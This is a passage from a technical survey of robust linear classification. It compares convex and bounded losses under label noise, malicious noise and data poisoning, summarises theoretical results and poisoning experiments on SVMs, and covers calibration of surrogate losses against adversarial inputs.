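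Talwar applies the argument to several noise models. For those that corrupt only labels, Talwar assumes that the clean inputs come from a fixed number of log-concave clusters with a standard deviation of about 1/√d in each direction, and that the margin is at least a constant times log(1/β)/√d. The required margin is small in absolute terms. Talwar calls a margin of about 1/√d "trivial" because random points of length about 1 typically lie that far from any boundary through the origin. With 10,000 features, that distance is 0.01. In the table, μ is the greatest distance of a cluster's mean from the origin.

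| Corruption | Tolerated fraction, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Malicious or nasty noise | γc |
| Adversarial label noise, including Massart noise | the smallest of 1/3, γ/μ and γ√d/log(γ√d) |
| Random label flips | the smallest of 1/3, γ/μ and γ√d |

If μ is of the same order as γ, and γ is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, the values in the last two rows are constants that do not shrink as d grows. Label noise is less harmful because the adversary cannot change the inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary input has a component of only about 0.01 in any given direction. Even if the adversary picks the worst inputs to mislabel, n corrupted labels have a combined pull of about n/√d, up to logarithmic factors, once n is large. The clean neighbours' pull is proportional to γ, which is of the same order as 1/√d, so both pulls shrink at about the same rate as d grows. An adversary who can alter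 inputs can point all n of them in the same direction, which gives a combined pull of n.

The condition also helps explain why random flips made the hinge loss fail on Long and Servedio's four examples in the third section. Those examples have many neighbours, since at least a quarter of the data lies at each location. But the margin was only 0.05, and a quarter of the data lay at (1, 0), where flipped labels all pull the classifier in the same direction. Talwar's condition guarantees that the hinge loss classifies everything correctly up to a flip rate of about 4%, and the exact calculation shows that it first fails at about 9.7%.

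### Which properties of the loss matter

Talwar requires that the loss never rise as t grows and that it be flat once t is above 1. The magnitude of its slope must be at least 1 for t below 1/2 and must never exceed some limit L. The tolerated fraction is divided by L. The loss need not be convex, and if a non-convex loss meets these conditions, the guarantee covers every stationary point.

The ramp loss does not meet them, because it is flat below t = -1. Clean neighbours that far on the wrong side have no effect on training, and gradient descent can get stuck, as it did on the moved-point data. The theorem therefore relies on misclassified examples continuing to affect training however far they are on the wrong side, which is the same property that made the hinge loss vulnerable to distant examples.

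The unhinged loss fails for the opposite reason, which is that it never becomes flat. In the fourth section, it misclassified half of a data set with clean labels because higher scores on examples that were already correct kept lowering the loss. Under the hinge loss, an example stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches t = 1.

The squared hinge meets the conditions if inputs and weights are bounded, but its slope can reach 2(1 + 1/γ). In the example with a margin of 0.15, this lowers the tolerated share of altered examples from 11% to about 0.8%. The logistic loss meets the conditions if it is multiplied by about 2.65 and held constant beyond t = 1.

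### Reweighting the examples before training

Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, removes the dependence on the margin under malicious noise. Corrupted examples do the most harm when they line up, and a group of aligned examples increases the spread of the data in that direction. The algorithm looks for this before it trains:

1. Discard every example whose input is longer than almost any clean input would be.
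2. Give each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, such that the weighted average of (v·x)² is at most σ̄² in every direction v of length 1. The limit σ̄² comes from the assumed spread of the clean data. The weights must add up to at least (1 - 2ρ₀)n, where ρ₀ is an upper limit on the noise rate.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over vectors w of length at most 1/γ.

Step 2 doesn't require knowing which examples are corrupted. It has a solution, because keeping all the clean examples and dropping all the corrupted ones would satisfy it. A linear program finds a solution in polynomial time, though not necessarily that one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any solution limits the pull of the corrupted examples to about nσ̄√ρ₀. Under Shen's assumptions, σ̄ is at most a constant times γ. The clean neighbours' pull is about γcn/4, so γ cancels when the two pulls are compared, and the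 method works if √ρ₀ is below a constant times c.

The assumptions are that the clean inputs come from at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters and that γ is at least 16·log(2/ε)/√d. Each cluster must have a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in any direction and a mean within 2γ of the origin. Under these assumptions, the method reaches an error of ε at any malicious noise rate up to 2⁻³², or about one example in 4.3 billion. The final inequality in the proof allows a higher rate of 2⁻²⁸, or about one in 270 million, and one in 262,144 with two clusters instead of 64.

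These numbers are far from practical. With 100 features, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 840 billion training examples, of which roughly 200 may be corrupted. Every clean example must also lie at least 85 times the maximum standard deviation from the boundary. Shen writes that little effort went into optimising the constants, but that the approach cannot bring the tolerated corruption rate close to one half.

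The result is important because of how it scales. Every earlier limit for an efficient method shrinks with the target error or the margin.

| Method | Assumptions about the clean data | Tolerated malicious noise, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio's 2011 algorithm | margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Localised hinge loss | one log-concave cluster, no margin | ε |
| Plain hinge loss (Talwar) | margin γ and log-concave clusters | γ |
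| Reweighted hinge loss (Shen) | margin γ and log-concave clusters | constant |

The localised method of Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2017) also reweights examples, in rounds that focus on the region near the current boundary. Shen (2021) proved in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* that the method needs only about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The rate of malicious noise that reweighted hinge loss provably tolerates doesn't shrink with the margin, but it is very small. With 64 clusters and the constants in the two proofs, plain hinge loss is guaranteed to tolerate more noise than the reweighted version unless the margin is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Under Shen's margin condition with a 1% target error, a margin that small would require more than 10¹⁸ features. The theorems therefore don't show that reweighting helps on any data set of realistic size,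 although it may work much better than the proof guarantees.

### Why the guarantee is weak

Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces both the tiny noise rate and the large margin to the method checking only the variance when it weights examples. Suppose 1% of the data are corrupted and the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction. If the attacker places the corrupted examples 10 standard deviations out, they add 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the average square, no more than the clean data contribute. Their pull, averaged over the training set, is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, ten times what it would be at a distance of 1. In general, if a fraction ρ of the data is corrupted, the pull is proportional to √ρ instead of ρ. Li proves that if the clean data have clusters at the same distance as the corrupted examples, no weighting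 that ignores labels and checks only the variance can do better on average.

Checking the average fourth power of v·x exposes these examples, because they add 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to an average that is 3 for Gaussian data. Li's algorithm limits the average 2q-th power for any whole number q, which reduces the pull to the order of q·ρ^(1 - 1/(2q)). At 1% noise, the factor ρ^(1 - 1/(2q)) falls from 0.1 for q = 1 to 0.032 for q = 2 and 0.022 for q = 3, but the factor q offsets much of this gain, and the running time grows as n raised to a multiple of q. The tolerated noise rate also never exceeds c/4.

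Under the margin condition, a lower target error requires clean data farther from the boundary, which is odd because the user can choose the target but not the data. Lowering the target from 1% to 0.1% raises the required distance from 85 to 122 standard deviations. Li shows that a method of this kind can keep the margin near 1/√d only by checking powers of order log(1/ε), which is slow. The proof covers methods that check a fixed set of averages once, so it may not apply to methods that filter repeatedly. Shen suggests one such approach, which uses the reweighted hinge loss inside the localised method.

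Li also found that one sampling step in Shen's proof assumes a noise rate of at least 1/8, far above the rate in the theorem. Li's repair leaves the theorem intact but increases the constant in the sample size.

### Sparse classifiers and cluster pruning

Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, adapt the method to classifiers that use only s of the d features. Their algorithm needs on the order of s²·log⁵d examples, compared with d·log⁴d for Shen's. If only ten of a million features matter, that is about 700 times fewer examples, ignoring constants. The algorithm tolerates a noise rate of 2⁻²⁸, and they write that more careful constants would raise this to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or about 0.05% for two.

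Two changes make this possible. First, the hinge step also limits the sum of the absolute weights to √s when w has length at most 1, which favours sparse vectors and keeps the problem convex. Second, the weighting step checks the spread only in nearly sparse directions, so it needs fewer examples to estimate it. Finding the sparse direction with the largest spread is NP-hard, so the algorithm checks a larger set that a semidefinite program can handle. Even without corruption, any method needs on the order of s·(log(1/ε) + log(d/s)) examples. There is some evidence that efficient methods need about s² when the data are corrupted.

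Adhikari and Zeng's *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) uses clustering instead of the weights. The algorithm groups the inputs into clusters, discards every example whose label differs from the majority label in its cluster, and then minimises an ordinary hinge loss. It tolerates nasty noise at a rate of up to 1/(4,096k²) for k classes. For two classes that is one example in 16,384, which is much higher than Shen's rate even though the adversary is stronger.

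The clusters don't have to be log-concave, but if we know only that their variance is bounded, the margin must grow like √(k/ε) instead of log(k/ε). For two classes and a 1% error, the clean examples must lie at least 80 standard deviations from the boundary, compared with at least 36 for log-concave clusters.

This last algorithm succeeds mainly because of its assumptions about the data. When the clusters are that far apart and each has a single label, giving a new input the label of its nearest cluster would classify almost everything correctly, so the hinge loss adds little beyond turning the clusters into one linear rule. The loss matters more in Talwar's and Shen's theorems, because misclassified points must keep influencing the classifier while correctly classified points stop doing so. The weights raise the tolerable corruption rate from one proportional to γ to a constant. But all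 three theorems fail if the clean data may contain many small clusters, because an attacker who controls 1% of the data can imitate a genuine cluster of about that size with its labels reversed. Li proves that when the number of clusters may be of order 1/ρ, no method can guarantee an error below ρ/(2(1 - ρ)), even with a margin.

### Reweighting compared with capping

Clipping, reweighting and capping all limit the effect of one distant example. For the twenty-example data set with one positive moved to x = M, the table shows how much loss the moved example adds to the clean rule's total. The reweighting column assumes that the learner limits the average of x² to 2, twice its value on the clean data, and leaves the other nineteen examples at full weight. The moved example can then have a weight of at most 21/M².

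| Position M | Hinge | Hinge, inputs clipped at 5 | Hinge, reweighted | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 19 | 20 | 6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 39 | 40 | 6 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 6 | 0.02 | 2 |

Under reweighting, a very distant example has almost no effect, and an attacker does best by staying just inside the limit, near M = 4.6. All three remedies preserve the clean rule here, but only the ramp loss makes training non-convex. Its cap depends on t, and therefore on w, whereas the weights depend only on the inputs and stay fixed as w changes. Unlike the ramp loss, reweighting requires the user to supply an upper limit on the noise rate and an estimate of the clean data's spread.

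The weights ignore labels, so they do not protect against a wrong label on a genuine input. In the example that opens the third section, 10% of the labels were wrong but the adversary had moved no inputs. The spread of the inputs exactly matches the learner's assumption, so every example can keep its full weight. The minimiser of the reweighted hinge loss therefore gets 90% of the labels wrong, as it did with the plain hinge loss, while the global minimiser of the ramp loss gets those 90% right.

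## What do experiments with poisoned data show?

The most thorough experiments on data poisoning use convex losses, usually the hinge loss of a support vector machine. They measure how much damage an attacker can do when a filter or the natural range of the features limits where poisoned examples can lie. Fewer experiments compare convex and bounded losses on the same corrupted data, and most of those corrupt it at random.

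### The worst attack that a filter lets through

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) consider an attacker who can add examples to a clean training set but cannot change the ones already there. At 30% poisoning, the attacker adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, so 23% of the resulting data is poisoned. Before training, the learner filters out any example that is too far from the mean of its class, either in total distance or in distance along the line joining the two class means. The learner then minimises the hinge loss on the remaining examples, with a limit on the length of w.

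Trying known attacks against this defence can't rule out a cleverer one, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculate a bound that covers every attack:

1. With enough data and a limited w, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
2. The hinge loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only raise the total.
3. Training minimises this total, so any fixed w has a total at least as high. (This assumes that the filter discards no clean examples that matter.)
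4. Against a fixed w, the attacker does best to put every added example at the permitted point with the highest loss.

For any w, the damage is therefore at most the average clean loss plus ε times that highest loss, where ε is the number of added examples divided by the number of clean ones. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the error rate has the same upper bound.

If the filter admits any x between -2 and 2 with either label, and the attacker adds two examples to the twenty-example data set, ε is 0.1. The clean rule w = -1 has no loss on the clean data, and the worst permitted example has a loss of 3, so the error is at most 30%. If the filter admits values up to 9, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound can also be very loose. With the limit at 2, no two added examples would cause a mistake, but the bound is still 30% because the calculation treats their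 loss as if it fell on the clean data.

The algorithm finds the w with the lowest bound by repeatedly looking up the worst permitted example for the current w, adding it to a list, and adjusting w to reduce the bound. The finished list is an attack, and because the loss is convex, the loss it causes approaches the bound as the data set grows. The gap between that loss and the bound is the most that a better attack could add.

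Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class means, which no real defender would know. They tested it on handwritten 1s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, with 13,007 training examples. They also used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs that a neural network had converted into 2,048 features each. With 30% poisoning, the bounds on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%.

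The bounds do not cover non-convex losses in general, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. The inequalities still hold if the learner finds the global minimum. The ramp loss never exceeds the hinge loss, so the 7% bound would also apply to the ramp loss's global minimiser under the same filter and limit on the weights w.

### Filters that learn from poisoned data

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may already contain the attacker's examples. The table compares the filter that uses these estimates with the one that used the true means.

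| Data set | Class means used by the filter | Examples added | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |

The attack on the digits places almost all of its examples at one spot. This pulls the estimated mean of their class towards them and rotates the line between the two class means. The filter then accepts examples far outside the region it would have allowed on clean data. The attacker needs many examples to do this. With at most 5% added, the worst average hinge loss was 0.12, so the filter still offered reasonable protection.

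On the film reviews, 3% poisoned data was enough even against the filter with the true means. Each review is a list of counts for 89,527 words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Those words give the attacker many ways to change an example while keeping it within the region the filter permits. A stronger attack may exist, because Steinhardt and colleagues had to use a rough method to round the attack's word counts to whole numbers.

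Two weaker attacks did much less damage on the image data. One copied clean examples and reversed their labels. The other adjusted its examples by gradient descent and seemed to get stuck in local minima. A defence that survives such attacks may therefore still fail against stronger ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later found this for defences that filter suspicious examples out of the training data.

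### Why some data sets resist without a filter

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found that some data sets resisted poisoning even without the filter. They ran four leading attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression, each adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the training data. The attacks usually did about the same damage on any one data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

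To explain this, they analyse one feature with a Gaussian distribution for each class. The attacker may place examples anywhere between -u and u, and the learner minimises the hinge loss with w fixed at either 1 or -1. They prove that an optimal attack places examples only at the two ends of the range, labelled positive at -u and negative at u. This attack either shifts the boundary a little or reverses the classifier.

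Suppose the class means are at -1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so 2.3% of clean examples fall on the wrong side. With 3% poisoning, the formula implies that shifting the boundary barely changes the error. But if u is at least 59, the learner switches to w = -1 and misclassifies 97.7% of clean examples.

A learner that can also shrink w fails sooner. As in the third section, the sign of its w depends on the average of y·x. The clean data contribute 1 to this average, and poisoned examples split evenly between the two ends contribute -0.03u, so the classifier reverses once u passes about 33. At that point the distance between the class means is 3% of the width of the permitted region, which equals the poisoning rate.

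For data with many features, Suya and colleagues measure distances and spread along the clean classifier's weight vector w. They divide the distance between the class means by the standard deviation within the classes and, separately, by the width of the permitted region. The table gives their results for the support vector machine.

| Data set | Clean error | Increase after 3% poisoning, in points | Separation / standard deviation | Separation / width of region |
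|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier with low error on clean data can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary cut the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack did as much damage as before. Logistic regression showed the same pattern, with error increases ranging from 1.8 points on the digits 1 and 7 to 33.1 points on Enron, so choosing a different convex loss made little difference.

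Enron is also the only dataset in the table whose last ratio is below the 3% poisoning rate, the threshold at which the one-feature classifier reverses. But that calculation is only a rough guide when there are thousands of features. Suya and colleagues added Steinhardt and colleagues' two filters to the Enron test, which raised this ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, twice the value for Dogfish. The attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. The other ratio stayed at 1.18, which suggests that restricting the attacker helps little when the classes overlap this much. Talwar's theorem is consistent with this, since it guarantees more for the hinge loss when the clean classes form tight clusters far from the boundary.

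The evidence for these two ratios is a correlation across seven data sets, two of which are versions of the same emails. The ratios for Adult look better than they otherwise would because Suya and colleagues calculated them only from test examples that the clean classifier got right. When calculated from all test examples, the ratios track Adult's final error but not the increase in error. Since no one can compute the optimal attack on these data, the digits may be less safe than they appear in the table.

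### Changing a single prediction

An attacker may care about only one decision, such as whether a bank approves a particular loan. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change training labels but not inputs, and who knows only that the learner will produce a linear classifier. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the targeted input the label the attacker wants.

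This is the same as the fewest training mistakes that a linear classifier can make while giving the target that label. It is 0-1 minimisation with one extra constraint, and Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. They therefore calculate two bounds:

- For the upper bound, they add more copies of the target, with the desired label, than there are training examples. They train a classifier on the enlarged set and count its mistakes on the original labels.
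- For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly with an integer program, and add up the results.

They then changed the labels that the upper bound had identified and trained a classifier on the altered data. The table gives results for six of their fifteen data sets, averaged over all the targets they tried.

| Data set | Training examples | Labels changed | Share of labels | Target received the desired label |
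|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-written digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing images, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Tweets, as word features | 18,000 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 100% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

Success rates are low for digits and census records because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists. Several linear rules may fit the changed labels, and training may return one that still gives the target its old label.

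The large numbers for tweets and loans don't show that those data sets are safe. If the best linear classifier already gets a fifth of the training labels wrong, the definition counts all of those as labels to change, although an attacker may not need to change them. The lower bound therefore doesn't guarantee that fewer changes would leave a trained classifier's prediction intact. The tweet results fit this explanation, because the count was nearly the same whichever prediction the attacker wanted to change, with a standard deviation of only 51 across targets.

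A comparison with IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the learner's loss, supports this. On sentences from film reviews, IP-Relabel changed 67 labels on average and succeeded for 61% of targets, while Gupta and colleagues' method changed 1,758 and succeeded for 99%. Gupta and colleagues also tried cleaning the labels with a nearest-neighbour filter, but it raised average robustness on only two of the fifteen data sets and lowered it on the rest.

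The experiments used only convex losses: the hinge, the logistic and a smoothed squared hinge. The measure does not depend on the loss, so it can't show whether a bounded loss would have been harder to attack.

### Convex and bounded losses on the same corrupted data

Recent direct comparisons mostly use random label flips. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss*, compared six losses. Three were convex (hinge, squared and pinball, a variant of the hinge that also penalises large correct margins). The three non-convex losses were the ramp loss, the 0-1 loss and a new loss, which is 1 for every mistake and falls smoothly to zero at a margin of 1. They flipped up to 10% of the labels in each class of two data sets, one of breast cancer records and one of Australian credit applications. All six methods became less accurate as the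 noise increased, but the new loss was the most accurate at every noise rate.

That ranking favours the method its inventors were proposing, and the methods had similar accuracy before the data was poisoned. On the clean credit data, the hinge and ramp losses tied at 85.5%, and the squared and new losses tied at 86.1%. On the clean cancer data, the hinge loss was half a percentage point ahead of the ramp loss. Accuracy varied by one to three points between the five test folds, so even a consistent lead could be small. The new loss did train quickly. On 30,000 simulated examples, its solver took 0.03 seconds, compared with 48 minutes for the ramp loss trained by the convex–concave procedure.

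*Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss* (2026) uses heavier corruption on 15 data sets. One test swaps 25% of the labels at random, and another adds Gaussian noise to every feature, with variance equal to 25% of that feature's variance. The new bounded loss had the highest average accuracy in both tests, although an older bounded loss was competitive with it when the classifier was linear. Among the convex losses, the elastic net version of the hinge did better than two rivals on clean data and under feature noise, but compared less well with them when labels were swapped. Mild noise in every feature produces few extreme examples, so capping the loss is less useful there.

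These results agree with two earlier ones. Freund found in 2009 that RobustBoost, which uses a non-convex loss, was much more robust than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's data with 10% of labels flipped. In the neural network test described in the fourth section, the ramp loss also beat the logistic loss under heavy label noise.

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the loss. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on MNIST lowered a linear support vector machine's accuracy from 84.0% to 79.1% and logistic regression's by 7.1 points. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. We would expect this stability from the third section's lemma about decision trees. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the support vector machine lost 6.6 points with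 10% of labels flipped but 6.0 with 20%, so differences of half a point in this experiment are probably due to chance.

Fewer experiments compare losses on data with altered inputs. In *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) simulated two Gaussian classes whose centres were one unit apart. In one version, 10% of the examples were labelled positive but formed a tight cluster 4.5 units behind the centre of the negative class. In another, 10% kept the correct label but had ten times the usual spread. They report that their method, a convex approximation to 0-1 minimisation, did better than standard support vector machines on data with noise and outliers.

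Choi and colleagues cap the loss on each example at some value λ and add the squared length of w. That penalty curves upwards enough to cancel the downward bends in the capped losses, so the total is convex. For this to work, the loss on a distant example has to approach its cap more gradually than the loss on a nearby one. Their formulas imply that no example can pull on w with a strength above 2√λ, however far away it is. The theorems that one example can break any convex loss don't apply, because they assume the same loss function for every example. But this limit doesn't prove that the method resists a coordinated attack, and Choi and colleagues did not test one.

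### Attacks aimed at a bounded loss

The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, and the elastic net tests, corrupt the data by a fixed procedure that ignores the learner. These attacks were not designed against any loss, so they did not transfer from a convex loss to a bounded one. This matters because Steinhardt and colleagues found that even reversing the labels of copied examples was far weaker than an attack that responded to the classifier.

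Park and colleagues' small arrhythmia test is an exception, because one of its two attacks defeated the 0-1 loss by exploiting a weakness in it. Xue and colleagues attacked 0-1 classifiers on larger image sets, but they altered the images after training, which is a different problem from poisoning.

An attack designed for the hinge loss would also be a poor test of the ramp loss. It tends to put its examples as far on the wrong side as the filter allows, where the ramp loss is flat and they have no influence on the classifier. An attacker who knew that the ramp loss is capped would place them near the boundary, where the slope is steepest, or gather enough of them in one place to outweigh the clean examples there. Someone who ran only the hinge-loss attack could easily conclude that the ramp loss was safe.

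The Enron emails would make a good test of bounded losses, which neither Steinhardt and colleagues nor Suya and colleagues trained on them. With 3% poisoning, the global minimiser of the ramp loss gets at most 6% of the clean training emails wrong, by the counting argument from the second section, provided that some linear classifier separates the clean emails. Such a classifier plausibly exists, because Steinhardt and colleagues' version has 5,166 word features and only 4,137 emails. The support vector machine's measured test error rose by 32 points. That rise isn't directly comparable with the 6% bound, since a classifier with so many features can fit its training emails and still do badly on new ones. Exact solvers cannot handle that many features, so the experiment would have to use a local method, and the attacker could then target the method's starting point and local minima as well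 as the loss.

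## Does the answer change when the attacker alters inputs after training?

Researchers often cite another group of theorems against convex losses, which concern an attacker who leaves the training data alone and alters inputs once the classifier is in use, like a spammer who rewords an email to get it past a filter. The learner wants a classifier that stays correct when the attacker moves a new input by up to a small distance r. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that no convex loss is calibrated for this problem with linear classifiers. Their theorem concerns untampered training data, but it is easy to mistake for a result about bad training data because the paper also points out that non-convex losses are important for handling outliers and noisy labels.

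### The target is a shifted 0-1 loss

Call an example a worst-case mistake if the classifier gets x, or any input within distance r of x, wrong. If w has length 1, this depends only on t:

1. Moving x by a vector v changes t by y(w·v).
2. The most damaging move goes straight towards the boundary for the full distance r, which lowers t by r.
3. The attacker can therefore cause a mistake exactly when t is at most r.

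The worst-case loss is 1 when t is at most r and 0 otherwise, which is the 0-1 loss shifted to the right by r. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends this to other measures of distance. If the attacker may change every feature by up to r, t can fall by r times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and 100 equal weights, that sum is 10, so changing each feature by 0.01 can lower t by 0.1.

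The same reasoning applies to any surrogate φ that never increases with t. Its highest value within distance r is φ(t - r). If φ is convex, so is φ(t - r), and training a linear classifier against worst-case inputs is still a convex problem. However, the solution may make many mistakes on those inputs.

### Inputs with evenly split labels

In the first section, a loss was calibrated if a score with the wrong sign always raised the lowest expected loss. For the shifted target, a score between -r and r must raise it too, because the attacker can push such an input across the boundary. The proof that convex losses fail uses an input where both labels are equally likely:

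1. At a score a, the expected loss is half of φ(a) + φ(-a).
2. If φ is convex, this sum is also convex, and it is the same at a and -a. No score can therefore have a lower expected loss than a = 0.
3. At a = 0, the attacker can turn either label into a mistake, so the worst-case loss is 1. At any score beyond r in either direction, it is only one half.

The learner can therefore minimise a convex loss at this input by choosing the worst possible score. The table gives expected losses at such an input for r = 0.2.

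| Loss | Score 0 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case 0-1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic, divided by log 2 | 1 | 1.007 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp shifted by 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The ordinary ramp loss fails too, because φ(a) + φ(-a) is constant, the same symmetry that made it immune to random label flips. Shifting it right by β gives min(2, max(0, 1 - t + β)). With β = 1, the loss falls from 2 at t = 0 to zero at t = 2, and scores near zero now have the highest expected loss, as they should. Bao and colleagues show that the shifted ramp is calibrated when β is between 1 - r and 1 + r, so a shift of 1 works for every r in their setting, where inputs have length at most 1. For the sigmoid loss, any positive shift works.

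### Hinge and ramp on the same data

Bao and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Gaussian classes in the plane, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (-0.3, -0.3). In a narrow strip just past the midline between the classes, they relabel all the positives as negative. With r = 0.1, 10.4% of examples lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to move them across it when the learner minimises a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% for a shifted ramp loss. But the hinge classifier makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

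We can see why by calculating the error rates for two parallel boundaries.

| Boundary | Ordinary error | Worst-case error, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between the classes | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| At the far edge of the strip | 0.1% | 7.2% |

The second boundary classifies the relabelled strip correctly, but it runs through a denser part of the positive class, where many examples are easy to push across it.

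Their tests on handwritten digits give weaker support for the theory. They trained classifiers to tell 0 from each of the other nine digits, again with r = 0.1. The worst-case error averaged 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge, 13.0% for the sigmoid and 28.6% for the logistic loss. The ramp had the lowest average, but they shifted the losses by 0.5, and at r = 0.1 the ramp is calibrated only for shifts between 0.9 and 1.1. The sigmoid is calibrated at a shift of 0.5, yet it did worse than the hinge on seven of the nine pairs.

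### Why a non-convex loss may still fail

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) studies classifiers that can assign any score to each input. Convex losses and the ordinary sigmoid and ramp losses fail here as well. Suppose both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius r, and the classifier's score is 0.001 everywhere except at the centre, where it is -0.001. Its expected loss is almost exactly φ(0), the minimum for a convex or symmetric loss. But the attacker can move any positive example to the centre and any negative example away from it, so the worst-case error is 100%, compared with 50% for predicting the same label everywhere. Shifting the sigmoid or ramp fixes this by giving scores near zero a higher expected loss than large ones.

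Meunier and colleagues also object that earlier papers counted a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses can fail even without an attacker, because a score of zero minimises the loss at an evenly split input but always counts as wrong. Convex losses still fail under other conventions when r is positive, because an attacker can then push an input with a score of zero to either side.

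*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result for convex losses to generalised linear models and one-layer neural networks. It also proves that for linear classifiers, no continuous loss of t is consistent with the worst-case target on every distribution. The shifted ramp is therefore not consistent, even though it is calibrated. Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibration was enough for consistency, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

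One of the counterexamples places the inputs evenly around a circle of radius 1, with r about 0.71. A prediction is then safe only for inputs within 45 degrees of w or -w. Labels are positive on the right half of the circle and negative in the lower left quarter. In the upper left quarter, they are negative with probability 3/4. The best w points up and to the right at 45 degrees, which keeps the noisy quarter out of both safe arcs, and its worst-case error is 50%. Minimising the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss gives a w at about 8 degrees, with a worst-case error of about 52.6%. The worst-case error depends only on labels in the safe arcs, but the surrogate losses also depend on labels elsewhere, where the attacker can cause a mistake whatever the label is.

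In another example, the positives lie on a vertical segment 0.109 to the right of the vertical axis, and the negatives lie on a matching segment to the left. The rule w = (1, 0) still classifies every point correctly after an attacker moves the points by up to 0.1 each. Minimizing the same four losses gives classifiers that are 76 to 78 degrees away from this rule and have a worst-case error of 7% to 8%. Minimizing a narrow ramp loss that reaches zero just above t = 0.1 gives a classifier with no worst-case errors.

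The hinge loss fails on this data because Awasthi and colleagues fix w at length 1. Scores then never exceed 1, so the hinge and unhinged losses have the same solution, which here points 77.6 degrees away from (1, 0). An ordinary support vector machine with a weak penalty can lengthen w until every example has zero loss. Its solution would point along (1, 0), because it maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

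### When convex losses work

If some linear classifier keeps every training example further than r from its boundary, a support vector machine with a weak enough penalty also finds such a classifier. Noisy labels cause trouble for convex losses only under some conditions. Bao and colleagues show that under Massart noise, where no input has evenly split labels, the hinge loss is calibrated for the worst-case target. The logistic loss is calibrated if the probability of the more likely label is always above a threshold, which is about 52.5% for r = 0.1.

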